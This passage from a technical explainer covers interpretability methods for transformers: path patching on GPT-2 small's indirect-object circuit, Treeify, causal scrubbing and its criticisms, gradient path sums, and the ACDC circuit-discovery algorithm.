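With two layers of 12 heads each, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through two heads, or 169 (13²) in total. Elhage and colleagues call each two-head term a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a head with its own attention weights and linear map. For example, if both heads move information forward by one token, the pair moves it by two. They suggest this may be why heads that attend exactly two tokens back seem to be rare.

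The expansion is exact only for fixed attention weights, but a real model computes new weights for every input. Elhage and colleagues describe fixing the weights by running the model twice, recording them in the first run and forcing the model to use them in the second. This leaves out every path that works by changing a head's attention weights.

Those paths need a separate expansion. A layer-2 head computes its queries and keys from the stream after layer 1. Each is a sum of 13 terms, one from the embedding and one from each of the 12 layer-1 heads, so the score for a pair of positions has 13 · 13 = 169 terms. Some terms contain a layer-1 head on only the query side or only the key side. Others contain one on each side and are products of two layer-1 contributions, like the Δu·Δv term in the network that multiplied its inputs. The softmax, which converts scores into weights, is also nonlinear,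 so the model as a whole isn't a sum over paths.

A layer-1 head can therefore affect a layer-2 head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, after the query, key and value. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. The induction heads in their two-layer model relied on K-composition with a head that attends to the previous token. The original chart of this model showed almost no other composition, but a software bug had distorted it. The corrected chart shows that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

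To check how much the two-head terms mattered, they used a procedure that already has the main ingredient of path patching, which is to insert values saved from one run into another:

1. Run the model and record all attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. The logits now contain the direct path and every path through one head.

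Each further run includes paths through one more head, and the improvement in the model's predictions measures their contribution. In the two-layer model, the two-head paths contributed little. Because the attention weights stayed fixed, this result covers only V-composition. It also gives only the combined contribution of all paths of a given length.

The algebra doesn't extend through the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP's nonlinear function doesn't distribute over a sum, so we can list the contributions that enter it, but we can't follow each one separately to the output. Researchers therefore needed an experiment to isolate a route through a model with MLPs.

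### Path patching in four passes

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced that experiment under the name path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary", which is the indirect object. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

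The reference input is a sentence of this kind. The counterfactual input is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and there is no single plausible answer. The sender is one attention head. The receivers are the query, key or value inputs of chosen later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Wang and colleagues label the passes A to D:

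- **Pass A.** Run the model on the counterfactual input and record all activations.
- **Pass B.** Do the same on the reference input.
- **Pass C.** Run the reference input with the sender's output from pass A. Freeze every other head at its output from pass B, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Save the query, key, value or final stream that each receiver would now have.
- **Pass D.** Run the reference input again, this time with the original sender. Replace only the receivers with the values saved in pass C, and compute everything after them as usual.

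The effect of the connection is the change in logit difference between the unmodified model and pass D, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Suppose the sender is a head in layer 7 and the receiver is the query of a head in layer 9. In pass C, the layer-9 head computes a new query, which the experimenter saves, but the head's output stays frozen. In pass D, the head uses the new query with its ordinary keys and values. This changes its attention weights and therefore its output, and later heads and MLPs respond to that output. They don't receive the layer-7 head's new output, because pass D doesn't contain it.

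There can be several receivers, and one may come before another. Changing the earlier receiver's output would normally alter the later one's query. But pass D overwrites that query with the value saved in pass C, so the later receiver's query reflects only the sender's influence.

Passes A and B run once for all senders, while C and D have to be repeated for each one. Testing all 144 heads against one set of receivers therefore takes at most 2 + 2 · 144 = 290 runs per pair of sentences. Testing every combination of heads and input slots would take far more, so Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and chose new receivers based on what they had just found.

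### What freezing the heads removes

Freezing the other heads in pass C blocks every route from sender to receiver that goes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, and Wang and colleagues count them as direct.

In the small network, Y = f1(A) + A, the measured direct effect of A on Y differs tenfold depending on whether f1 is an MLP or an attention head, even if it computes the same function. Suppose A is the sender, Y is the receiver, and 6 replaces 3 as A's value. If f1 is an MLP, pass C recomputes it, and Y receives 36 + 6 = 42, a direct effect of 30. If f1 is an attention head, pass C freezes it at 9, and Y receives 9 + 6 = 15, a direct effect of 3.

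In GPT-2 small, a head in the tenth layer has three MLPs between it and the logits. A route can pass through or skip each MLP, so a single path patch from this head to the final residual stream covers 2³ = 8 routes. If the experimenter also froze the MLPs, only the direct route would remain, in which the head's output stays in the stream until the final normalisation. Each MLP would then be a separate node, and the circuit would have to include those that mattered.

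Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out because they were studying attention heads. They report that the model still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. The MLPs therefore contribute something, and path patching with recomputed MLPs attributes part of that contribution to the heads that feed them.

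Recomputing the MLPs also makes a second run necessary. An MLP between sender and receiver must use the patched sender's output when it feeds the receiver, but the original sender's output when it feeds any other head. It has the first value in pass C and the second in pass D. In the hierarchy of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, this is a path intervention that violates edge consistency, because the link from the sender to the MLP carries different values depending on where the signal goes next.

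### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues first took the final stream at the last word of the prompt as the receiver and tested every head as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally support the right answer. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

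The three supporting heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They call these heads name movers. The two opposing heads also attend to names, but lower the score of the name they attend to.

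Wang and colleagues next asked how the name movers select "Mary" instead of "John". They tested only the name movers' query inputs. The values seemed to hold just the name, and the key for "Mary" was unlikely to contain much information about the task because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before anything has been repeated. They found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, whose output normally lowers the name movers' attention to the first "John". They call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

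They then tested all three inputs of the S-inhibition heads. The values had the largest effect, the keys had a smaller one, and the queries had no significant effect. Some earlier heads affected the result through both keys and values. For heads 3.0 and 0.1, which detect repeated tokens, these two effects had opposite signs. Patching either head's output for every later component that reads it would have shown only the combined effect.

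| Heads | Number | Receiver through which they appeared | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| name movers | 3 | final stream | copy "Mary" to the output |
| negative name movers | 2 | final stream | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| backup name movers | 8 | final stream, with the name movers knocked out | mostly copy names |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | queries of the name movers | turn attention away from "John" |
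| duplicate token heads | 3 | values or keys of the S-inhibition heads | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| induction heads | 4 | values or keys of the S-inhibition heads | detect the same thing by way of the token after the first "John" |
| previous token heads | 2 | keys of the induction heads | mark a token with the one before it |

This brings the total to 26 heads. The last step confirmed the usual account of induction. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John" showed clear effects from two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token. No head had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries.

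Path patching found the connections but not what passed along them. For that, Wang and colleagues went back to patching whole heads, with specially built sentences. The S-inhibition heads could be sending the name "John" (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the token signal lowered it to 1.77. With both reversed it was −3.16, which means the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple sum fits all the cases they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

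logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token,

where each signal is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and the token signal is 0 if it refers to a random name. So the heads communicate mainly by pointing to a place in the sentence.

The backup name movers show how much a result can depend on freezing. Path patching gave the three name movers a large direct effect on the logits, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In a knockout, the outputs of later heads can change. The two opposing heads became less negative, with head 10.7 even turning positive, and heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors. In pass C the other heads are frozen, so they can't compensate. The results don't conflict, because path patching measures what a head contributes directly while the other heads behave as usual, and a knockout measures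 how much the model loses without it.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it, at every token position, with that head's average output on the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56). This supports the list of heads, but it is weaker evidence for the connections drawn between them, because the remaining heads could still influence each other along any connection, including ones absent from the diagram, and all the MLPs were intact. Path patching had shown that the drawn connections have an effect, but it had not ruled out effects from the others. A search for weak points also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference, so the account of the heads was incomplete too.

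The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

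### Path patching as a recursive interchange intervention

The four-pass description is a procedure whose details depend on the architecture of GPT-2. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that applies to any causal model without cycles. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, such as a neural network.

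Their basic operation is the interchange intervention, which sets chosen variables to the values they would have on another input. In a recursive interchange intervention, the new values come from a run that itself contains an interchange intervention.

Let b be the reference input and s the counterfactual input. Let H be the senders, F the frozen variables, and R a receiver. For each receiver, the definition first builds the intervention

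i(R) = {H as on input s, F without R as on input b}.

The path patch then runs the model on b, with each receiver R set to the value it would have on b under i(R). The settings in pass C correspond to i(R), and the final run is pass D. F leaves out R so that R's value can change when we recompute it. For the experiments on GPT-2, F contains the other attention heads, and the queries, keys and values have to be separate variables so that any one of them can be a receiver on its own.

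In the small network, with A as the sender, f1 as the receiver and nothing frozen, i(f1) sets A to 6. The path patch then gives 39, which matches the earlier result for changing only f1's use of A.

The recursion can continue. To send x = 2 along x → f0 → A → f1 → Y only, we start with the value of f0 on the counterfactual input and make each receiver the sender of the next step:

```
f0 on input 2                          = 4
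A  on input 1, with f0 set to 4        = 5
f1 on input 1, with A set to 5         = 25
Y  on input 1, with f1 set to 25       = 28
```

The recursion of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also gave 28. It starts at the outcome and determines what each input should be, while this procedure starts at the sender and works forwards, the order in which a program would run it.

Under this definition, "path patching" covers several experiments that differ in the set F they freeze. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler versions freeze nothing, so the patch carries the sender's influence on the receiver along all routes between them, including those through other heads. Two studies can use the same sender, receiver and inputs and get different effects because they froze different sets F, so a reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing what the study froze.

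### One copy of the input for every reader

In pass D, Wang and colleagues could patch a query without changing the key or value because each of these vectors belongs to one slot of one head. But a slot's input usually has no separate copy to patch, because all heads in a layer read the same stored stream in all three slots.

TransformerLens, an open-source library for experiments on the internals of language models, implements the solution from the background section by copying the value once for each use. In the library's `HookedTransformer` class, the option `use_split_qkv_input` gives every head separate copies of the residual stream for its query, key and value. Another option, `use_hook_mlp_in`, gives the MLP its own copy. The experimenter can then replace a sender's contribution in one copy without changing the others.

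This method can patch one or many edges in a single run. It doesn't reproduce the four-pass method, though, because the copy contains only the sender's own contribution to the stream. Any change that reaches the receiver through an MLP is missing unless the experimenter adds it separately.

The sender's contribution isn't always available either. Elhage and colleagues point out that standard code stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. This gives the same total as adding the heads' outputs, but never computes those outputs separately. TransformerLens also has an option for this, `use_attn_result`, which computes each head's output before adding them.

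These options are off by default because the copies take a lot of memory. The stream in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each token position. With 12 heads and three slots per head, each layer needs 36 copies of it instead of one. At four bytes per number, that is about 113 megabytes per layer for a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts. Keeping the copies for all 12 layers, for instance to compute gradients, takes about 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 38 megabytes for one copy per layer. For GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads and a stream of 1,600 numbers, the copies take about 24 gigabytes. The MLP inputs add little because there is only one MLP per layer.

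## Copying the graph into a tree so that every path has its own input, 2022–2023

Wang and colleagues' four-pass procedure measures how one sender affects chosen receivers. But an explanation of a behaviour usually involves many paths from the input to the output. To test the explanation in one experiment, we have to send the reference input along some paths and the counterfactual input along the rest. The original graph doesn't allow this because its paths share nodes. In the small network, all four paths start at the same x and pass through the same A.

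Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this with an operation called Treeify. When several later nodes read the same value, Treeify gives each of them its own copy, together with copies of everything needed to compute it. In the small network, f1 and Y both read A, so each gets its own A, with its own f0 and x. Within each copy, x still feeds both f0 and A, so we copy x again. Whatever order we copy in, the result is a tree with four copies of the input, one for each path.

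In algebra, this means expanding the formula until only x is left and then giving each x its own label:

Y = f1(A) + A = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

Y = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

If all four copies hold the same number, the tree gives the same output as the network. The reference input is x = 1, and we can put the counterfactual value 2 into one copy at a time.

| Copy set to 2 | Path | Y | Change |
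| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x3 | x → f0 → A → f1 → Y | 25 + 2 + 1 = 28 | +16 |
| x2 | x → A → f1 → Y | 16 + 2 + 1 = 19 | +7 |
| x1 | x → f0 → A → Y | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 | +2 |
| x0 | x → A → Y | 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 | +1 |

The effects of x1 and x0 add up to 3, which is the effect of changing Y's direct use of A. The effects of x3 and x2 add up to only 23, although changing f1's use of A had an effect of 27. The missing 4 is again a cross term, the 2 · 2 · 1 that appears when f1 squares 3 + 2 + 1.

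The result for x3 matches the earlier calculations, in which the edge from A to f1 carried a 5. But A doesn't equal 5 in either the reference run or the counterfactual run, so an experimenter who patches edges only with values saved from those runs can't perform this path intervention. The 5 must come from a computation that mixes the two inputs.

### Scoring a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues express a hypothesis as a set of important paths. To test it, they give those paths the reference input and all other paths the counterfactual input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Vig and colleagues had instead changed the parts they thought important and looked for an effect.

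A complete hypothesis also specifies the graph, the pairs of inputs, and a measure δ of how much two outputs differ. Let G(x) be the network's output on x, and let H(r, c) be the tree's output with the reference input r on the important paths and the counterfactual input c on the rest. Then

average unexplained effect = average of δ(G(r), H(r, c))

average total effect = average of δ(G(r), G(c))

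proportion explained = 1 − average unexplained effect / average total effect.

In the small network, with a single pair of inputs and the absolute difference as δ, we get:

| Important paths | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 42 | 30 | 0% |
| x → A → f1 → Y | 31 | 19 | 37% |
| x → f0 → A → f1 → Y | 22 | 10 | 67% |
| both paths through f1 | 15 | 3 | 90% |
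| all four | 12 | 0 | 100% |

These percentages aren't shares that belong to the paths, since 37 and 67 add up to more than 90. The proportion can also be negative, because patching some of the paths can disturb the output more than changing the whole input does. Including every path gives 100% by definition, so a high figure means little unless the set of paths is small.

The score also depends on the choice of δ. In a language model, the experimenter can make the loss part of the graph, where the loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Paths that only shift probability among the wrong tokens then count as unimportant. But a very confident model has a very large loss when its input is replaced, which inflates the total effect, so even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100%.

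### The induction heads, path by path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this measure to test the usual account of induction on a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Judging by the attention weights, head 0.0 was the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. They ran the test on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts held out from training.

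The experiment tested only paths through the two induction heads. When all of these paths received a different text chosen at random, the loss changed by an average of 0.702 per token, which defines 0% on the scale.

Take a text of the form A B … A, where an induction head at the second A should predict B. The first hypothesis made one claim about each input slot of the induction heads:

- The values depend only on the token B, read directly from its embedding.
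- The queries depend only on the second A, also read directly.
- The keys at B depend only on the output of head 0.0.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each claim with the other two slots untouched, and then all three together. They repeated this after adding paths.

| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first version | 64.1% | 48.7% | about 53% | 28.2% |
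| with the token at the same position, through any layer-0 head | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| with a window of three tokens for queries and keys | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| with extra paths to the keys of head 1.5 | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The first addition concerned layer-0 heads that attend partly to their own position. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the current token to the stream, and the induction heads could have learned to read that copy as well as the embedding. To test this for the queries, the experimenters computed them on a spliced text that took its last token from the reference input and all earlier tokens from the counterfactual one. They made the matching change for the values. For the keys, they let the token before B arrive through any layer-0 head but excluded all earlier tokens. This barely improved the keys, which suggested that the earlier tokens mattered.

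Other layer-0 heads, especially 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. A model with such heads can predict B more strongly when the last two or three tokens all match the ones before B. Allowing a window of three tokens for the queries and keys, the shortest that worked well, raised the combined figure to 55.2%.

The hypothesis now included all the paths that induction should need, so the experimenters looked at where it still failed. For individual texts, they averaged over many counterfactual texts and marked each token where patching raised or lowered the loss. The loss tended to rise on words that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport". They concluded that head 1.5 performs both induction and what they call parroting, which raises the predicted probability of any word that has already appeared, whatever the preceding token. The head could do this by attending to earlier tokens according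 to how often such tokens recurred in the training data.

Results on narrower sets of tokens support this. The experimenters reported that the 55.2% hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction is useful, but only 46% on uncommon tokens that had already occurred in the text. (The same comparison gives 44% rather than 55.2% for all tokens, perhaps because it covers head 1.5 alone.) To repeat a word, head 1.5 needs information about which word is at the position it attends to. The experimenters therefore added the paths that carry this token into the head's keys, and the resulting hypothesis explained the final 73.5%.

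The standard account therefore describes real connections, but by itself it explains little more than a quarter of these two heads' effect on the loss. A test of whole heads couldn't have shown this, because every version of the hypothesis included the same two induction heads.

### What the counterfactual input leaves out

A second experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the replacement values. They prompted GPT-2 small with "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N, and round numbers are more likely. To find the heads that use N, they patched all paths through one head at a time, using values from a prompt with a different number. They compared this with causal tracing, which corrupts the input with random noise instead.

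Corruption picked out more heads, and two of them, 5.6 and 6.1, explain part of the difference.

| Head changed | Probability of a number, after corruption | Probability of a number, after patching another number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| all heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, whatever the number is. Noise destroys this information, but patching excludes the heads because a different number preserves it. They add that nobody can tell which method describes the mechanism more accurately without knowing it independently.

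They also ranked the heads by the effect of patching each one and added them to a hypothesis in that order. Treating only heads 9.1 and 8.8 as important recovered 72.8%, and treating eight of the 144 heads as important recovered 98.0%. They describe this greedy search as a quick starting point that is unlikely to find the best set.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching can test whether a path matters, but not what information it carries. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues, including Goldowsky-Dill, had already described a way to test both. Both methods come from researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

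A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts: the network's computation graph, a second graph called the interpretation, and a mapping from the interpretation's nodes to some of the network's nodes. In one example, the input is three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B computes the same for the second, node D computes whether at least one of the two is greater than 3, and the third number and node C are irrelevant.

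This allows two kinds of replacement. On the input (5, 6, 7), we may replace A's value with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We may also replace C's value with its value on any input at all. The algorithm makes as many replacements as it can in one run:

1. Choose a reference input and start at the output node.
2. For each value the node reads that the interpretation includes, draw another input from the dataset on which the matching interpretation node gives the same result. Go to that earlier node and repeat, with the new input as its reference.
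3. For all the other values the node reads, draw one random input and use the values they take on it.
4. Compute the node from the replaced values.

The hypothesis passes if the average loss stays close to that of the original network. The algorithm visits a shared node once for every path that leads to it and draws new inputs each time, which has the same effect as copying the graph into a tree, although the algorithm never builds one.

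The small network shows what this adds to path patching, which could only have shown that the paths through f1 matter. Let x be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Since A is 3x, f1 returns 9x², which depends on the size of x but not on its sign. Suppose the hypothesis is that f1 represents the size of x, while Y reads A in full. For x = 1, the only other permitted input for f1 is −1. With that input, f1 still returns 9 and Y stays at 12. If the hypothesis were instead that f1 represents the sign of x, we could replace 1 with 2 for f1. Y would then change to 36 + 3 = 39, so that hypothesis fails.

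Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In Redwood's interpretation, the three heads that pass information to the output each perform a check, such as whether the string has as many opening as closing brackets. A description of how two of these heads work recovered 88% of the performance, and a description of the third recovered 84%. The two descriptions together recovered 72%, in a test that combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

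The second test, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used a two-layer model with the same design as the one in the later study. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads in both models. The simple hypothesis recovered 35% of what the two heads contributed to the loss. Adding the usual attention of layer-0 heads to the current and previous tokens raised this to 62%, and a window of three tokens raised it to 76%. The researchers then found three heads in layer 0 that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unaltered gave 91%, but made the hypothesis vague about what they do. Replacing the three heads that attend to earlier copies with versions that attend only to the current token made the hypothesis more specific, but lowered the figure by five percentage points.

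These figures aren't comparable with the 28.2% to 73.5% of the 2023 study. The 2022 experiments used only tokens chosen because induction often helps predict what follows them, and they compared average losses, so increases on some tokens could offset decreases on others. The 2023 study averaged the size of the change on every token. But both studies found that induction heads depend on more paths than the standard account includes.

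### One counterfactual input or several

When a hypothesis leaves out several paths, the experimenter has to decide whether they all receive the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same one for all of them. Causal scrubbing samples a separate counterfactual input for each node and uses it for all of that node's unimportant inputs.

Suppose only the path x → A → f1 → Y is important in the small network. With one shared counterfactual input c, the output is

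f1(f0(c) + 1) + f0(c) + c,

which is 25 + 4 + 2 = 31 for c = 2. Causal scrubbing draws one input for the unimportant part of f1's copy of A and another for Y's direct use of A. If these are 2 and 3, the output is f1(4 + 1) + 6 + 3 = 34.

Redwood Research use a separate input for each unimportant path because they want to perform every replacement that the hypothesis permits, since any of them could expose a mistake. If two paths carry nothing relevant, it shouldn't matter whether their information comes from the same text. With a shared input, the information on these paths is still consistent, and the network may depend on that consistency even if that dependence isn't part of the hypothesis.

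Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give four reasons for sharing a counterfactual input between paths. One applies to networks where several components do the same job and a later node averages their outputs. Suppose that, on any given input, three components all return 1 or all return −1. The average is still 1 or −1 when they share a counterfactual input. With three separate inputs, the average can be 1/3, a value the later node has never received, and the output may change for that reason alone.

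Another reason is cancellation. Suppose f0(x) is close to −x on the data, so f0(x) + x is always near zero. Patching either path alone has a large effect, but together the paths contribute almost nothing. If both paths receive 2, the sum is about 0, but if one receives 2 and the other 5, it is about 3 or −3. Using the same input for both paths correctly shows that we can ignore the pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that this holds only for data on which the paths cancel.

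Their third reason is that the result shouldn't depend on how we draw the graph. If a node is unimportant and we split it into parts that add up to it, the parts together should also be unimportant. Giving each part a separate input breaks this rule. Redwood Research accepts this argument for inputs to the same node, and gives it as the reason for the shared draw in step 3. Otherwise, the score would depend on whether we drew an attention layer as one node or as separate heads.

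The last reason is the amount of computation. In the formula with c, the term f0(c) appears twice, but a program has to compute it only once. With the separate inputs 2 and 3, it would have to compute both f0(2) and f0(3).

Redwood Research acknowledge that giving each path its own input is not always the stricter test. Suppose two unimportant paths carry the same random noise, with variance 1. In the original network, their sum has variance 4, but if separate inputs make the noise on the two paths independent, the sum has a variance of only 2. The scrubbed network then has less noise than the original, so the hypothesis may score better than it should.

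Giving all the omitted paths the same input tests whether they matter as a group, while giving each path its own input also tests whether the relations among them matter. The shared input seems the better default for leaving a group of paths out of an explanation, because it doesn't create inconsistencies between paths that no text would produce. The induction experiments of 2022 also used only one other text for each example, so in this respect they were closer to path patching than to the general algorithm.

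### Objections to causal scrubbing

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. It did well on a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct one had no loss, and the loss grew with the number of wrong steps. They then looked for false hypotheses that the method would accept.

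One group of failures comes from hypotheses that aren't specific enough. If the interpretation has a single node for "sorts the list", the test can't show which sorting algorithm the network uses, because quicksort and mergesort give the same output. A reply to the post pointed out that this depends on how detailed the interpretation is. An interpretation that breaks quicksort into several nodes would fail on a network that uses mergesort.

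The more serious failures come from averaging. In one example, the input is two random bits and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The network returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis being tested is that only the second bit matters, which is false. Causal scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, and the network is still wrong half the time, though on different inputs. The average loss is unchanged, so the hypothesis passes.

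A network that returned random answers would do equally well on that task, but another example in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* doesn't have this weakness. The network adds up a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, and its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time, and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

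Taking the size of the change on each example before averaging fixes both examples. In the list example, the loss changes by 2 half the time, so the average unexplained effect is 1 instead of 0. In the two-bit example, the hypothesis explains 0%, because the network never uses the only path that is important under the hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite the problem with averaging first in discussing their choice of measure.

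Averaging first can still be useful when the cancellation is deliberate. Suppose we want to find where a model stores facts about animal sizes, so we ask it which of two animals is bigger. Some components will just favour common words. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, the effects of these components cancel on average, and the test excludes them.

In the comments on the post, readers disagreed about whether to compare losses. One critic wanted to compare the full output distributions of the original and altered networks instead. A causal scrubbing author replied that this would count random interference inside the network against an explanation, even though understanding the interference wouldn't help predict how the network behaves on new data. The critic answered that a component with no net effect on one dataset might be decisive on another. The choice depends on whether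 we want to explain the network's average performance on given data or the outputs themselves. Comparing output distributions is more relevant to claims about which connections a network uses.

The same author suggested treating causal scrubbing as a way to compute a strong prediction of the hypothesis. Failing the test is evidence against the hypothesis, but passing doesn't prove it, because a false hypothesis can make a true prediction. He also proposed choosing the permitted replacements that make the hypothesis look worst, instead of drawing them at random. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would catch their examples, but expected it to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

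In the original post, Redwood Research had listed further weaknesses of the method. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which of them a node detects. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The alternatives are not uniformly stricter. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three approaches and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

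It was unclear how to interpret an intermediate score. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote that he no longer thought he knew what scores such as 20% or 50% meant. Such a score could mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but lacks many small details. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris wrote that the low scores were one reason the group stopped working on interpretability.

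### Enough paths, but not all of them

A hypothesis can score 100% and still leave out paths that contribute to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote. Suppose five identical components vote on the output, and the hypothesis includes only three of them. The other two receive the counterfactual input and may change their votes, but the three still form a majority, so the output doesn't change and the unexplained effect is zero. The same is true for any three of the five components, so ten different hypotheses score 100%.

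The measure therefore tests whether the chosen paths are enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency), not whether the list contains everything that takes part (completeness). By default, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the smaller of two sets with equal scores, which in this case favours the incomplete list. They expect the same in real networks when several related cues feed a function that levels off, since a few strong cues can push it close to its limit. The omission matters because someone who removed only the components on a sufficient list could find that others take over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

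They also acknowledge that a small average effect can hide a large effect on rare inputs, and that a hypothesis that holds on one dataset may fail on a wider one. Using patching to prove that a hypothesis always holds would mean testing every possible input.

### Sharing work between paths

The tree is useful for defining an experiment, but it has one copy of the input for every path, which makes it far too large to build for a real model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid building it by computing repeated parts only once, which works because every copy holds one of just two inputs. For example, two runs are enough to test the hypothesis that all paths through one head are unimportant. A hypothesis that separates many overlapping paths requires more runs, because a node then has a different value for each mixture of inputs that reaches it. For causal scrubbing, which draws new inputs along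 the way, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

Gradients allow much more sharing. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a value changes slightly. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) states that a path's gradient is the product of its edges' gradients, and that the total gradient is the sum over all paths. At x = 1, f0 has a gradient of 2, f1 has a gradient of 2 · 3 = 6, and every other edge has a gradient of 1. The four paths therefore contribute 12, 6, 2 and 1, for a total of 21.

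Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gets the same total without listing the paths. It works backwards from Y, adding the gradients of the two routes from A to Y (6 + 1 = 7) and multiplying the result by the sum for the two routes from x to A (2 + 1 = 3). The computation grows with the number of edges instead of the number of paths. But gradients describe only very small changes. When x changed from 1 to 2, the two paths through f1 had effects of 16 and 7, while their gradients would predict 12 and 6.

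## Scoring every edge in a model, 2023–2026

In the experiments described so far, a researcher chose which senders, receivers or paths to test. From 2023 on, researchers wrote programs that evaluate every edge in a model and return the important ones as a circuit. Testing edges separates the different uses of a node's output, which testing whole nodes cannot do. There are also few enough edges to test one by one (32,491 in GPT-2 small), whereas there are too many paths.

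### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. They named their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with the full graph and a threshold τ:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual inputs and save the value of every node.
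2. Start at the output node and move towards the input, reaching each node only after all the nodes that read it.
3. At each node, test the incoming edges one at a time. Give the edge its saved counterfactual value, leave all earlier deletions in place, and run the model on the reference inputs.
4. Measure how much further the predictions have moved from those of the unmodified model. If the increase is below τ, delete the edge, which means that it carries the counterfactual value from then on. Otherwise, restore it.

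ACDC's standard measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

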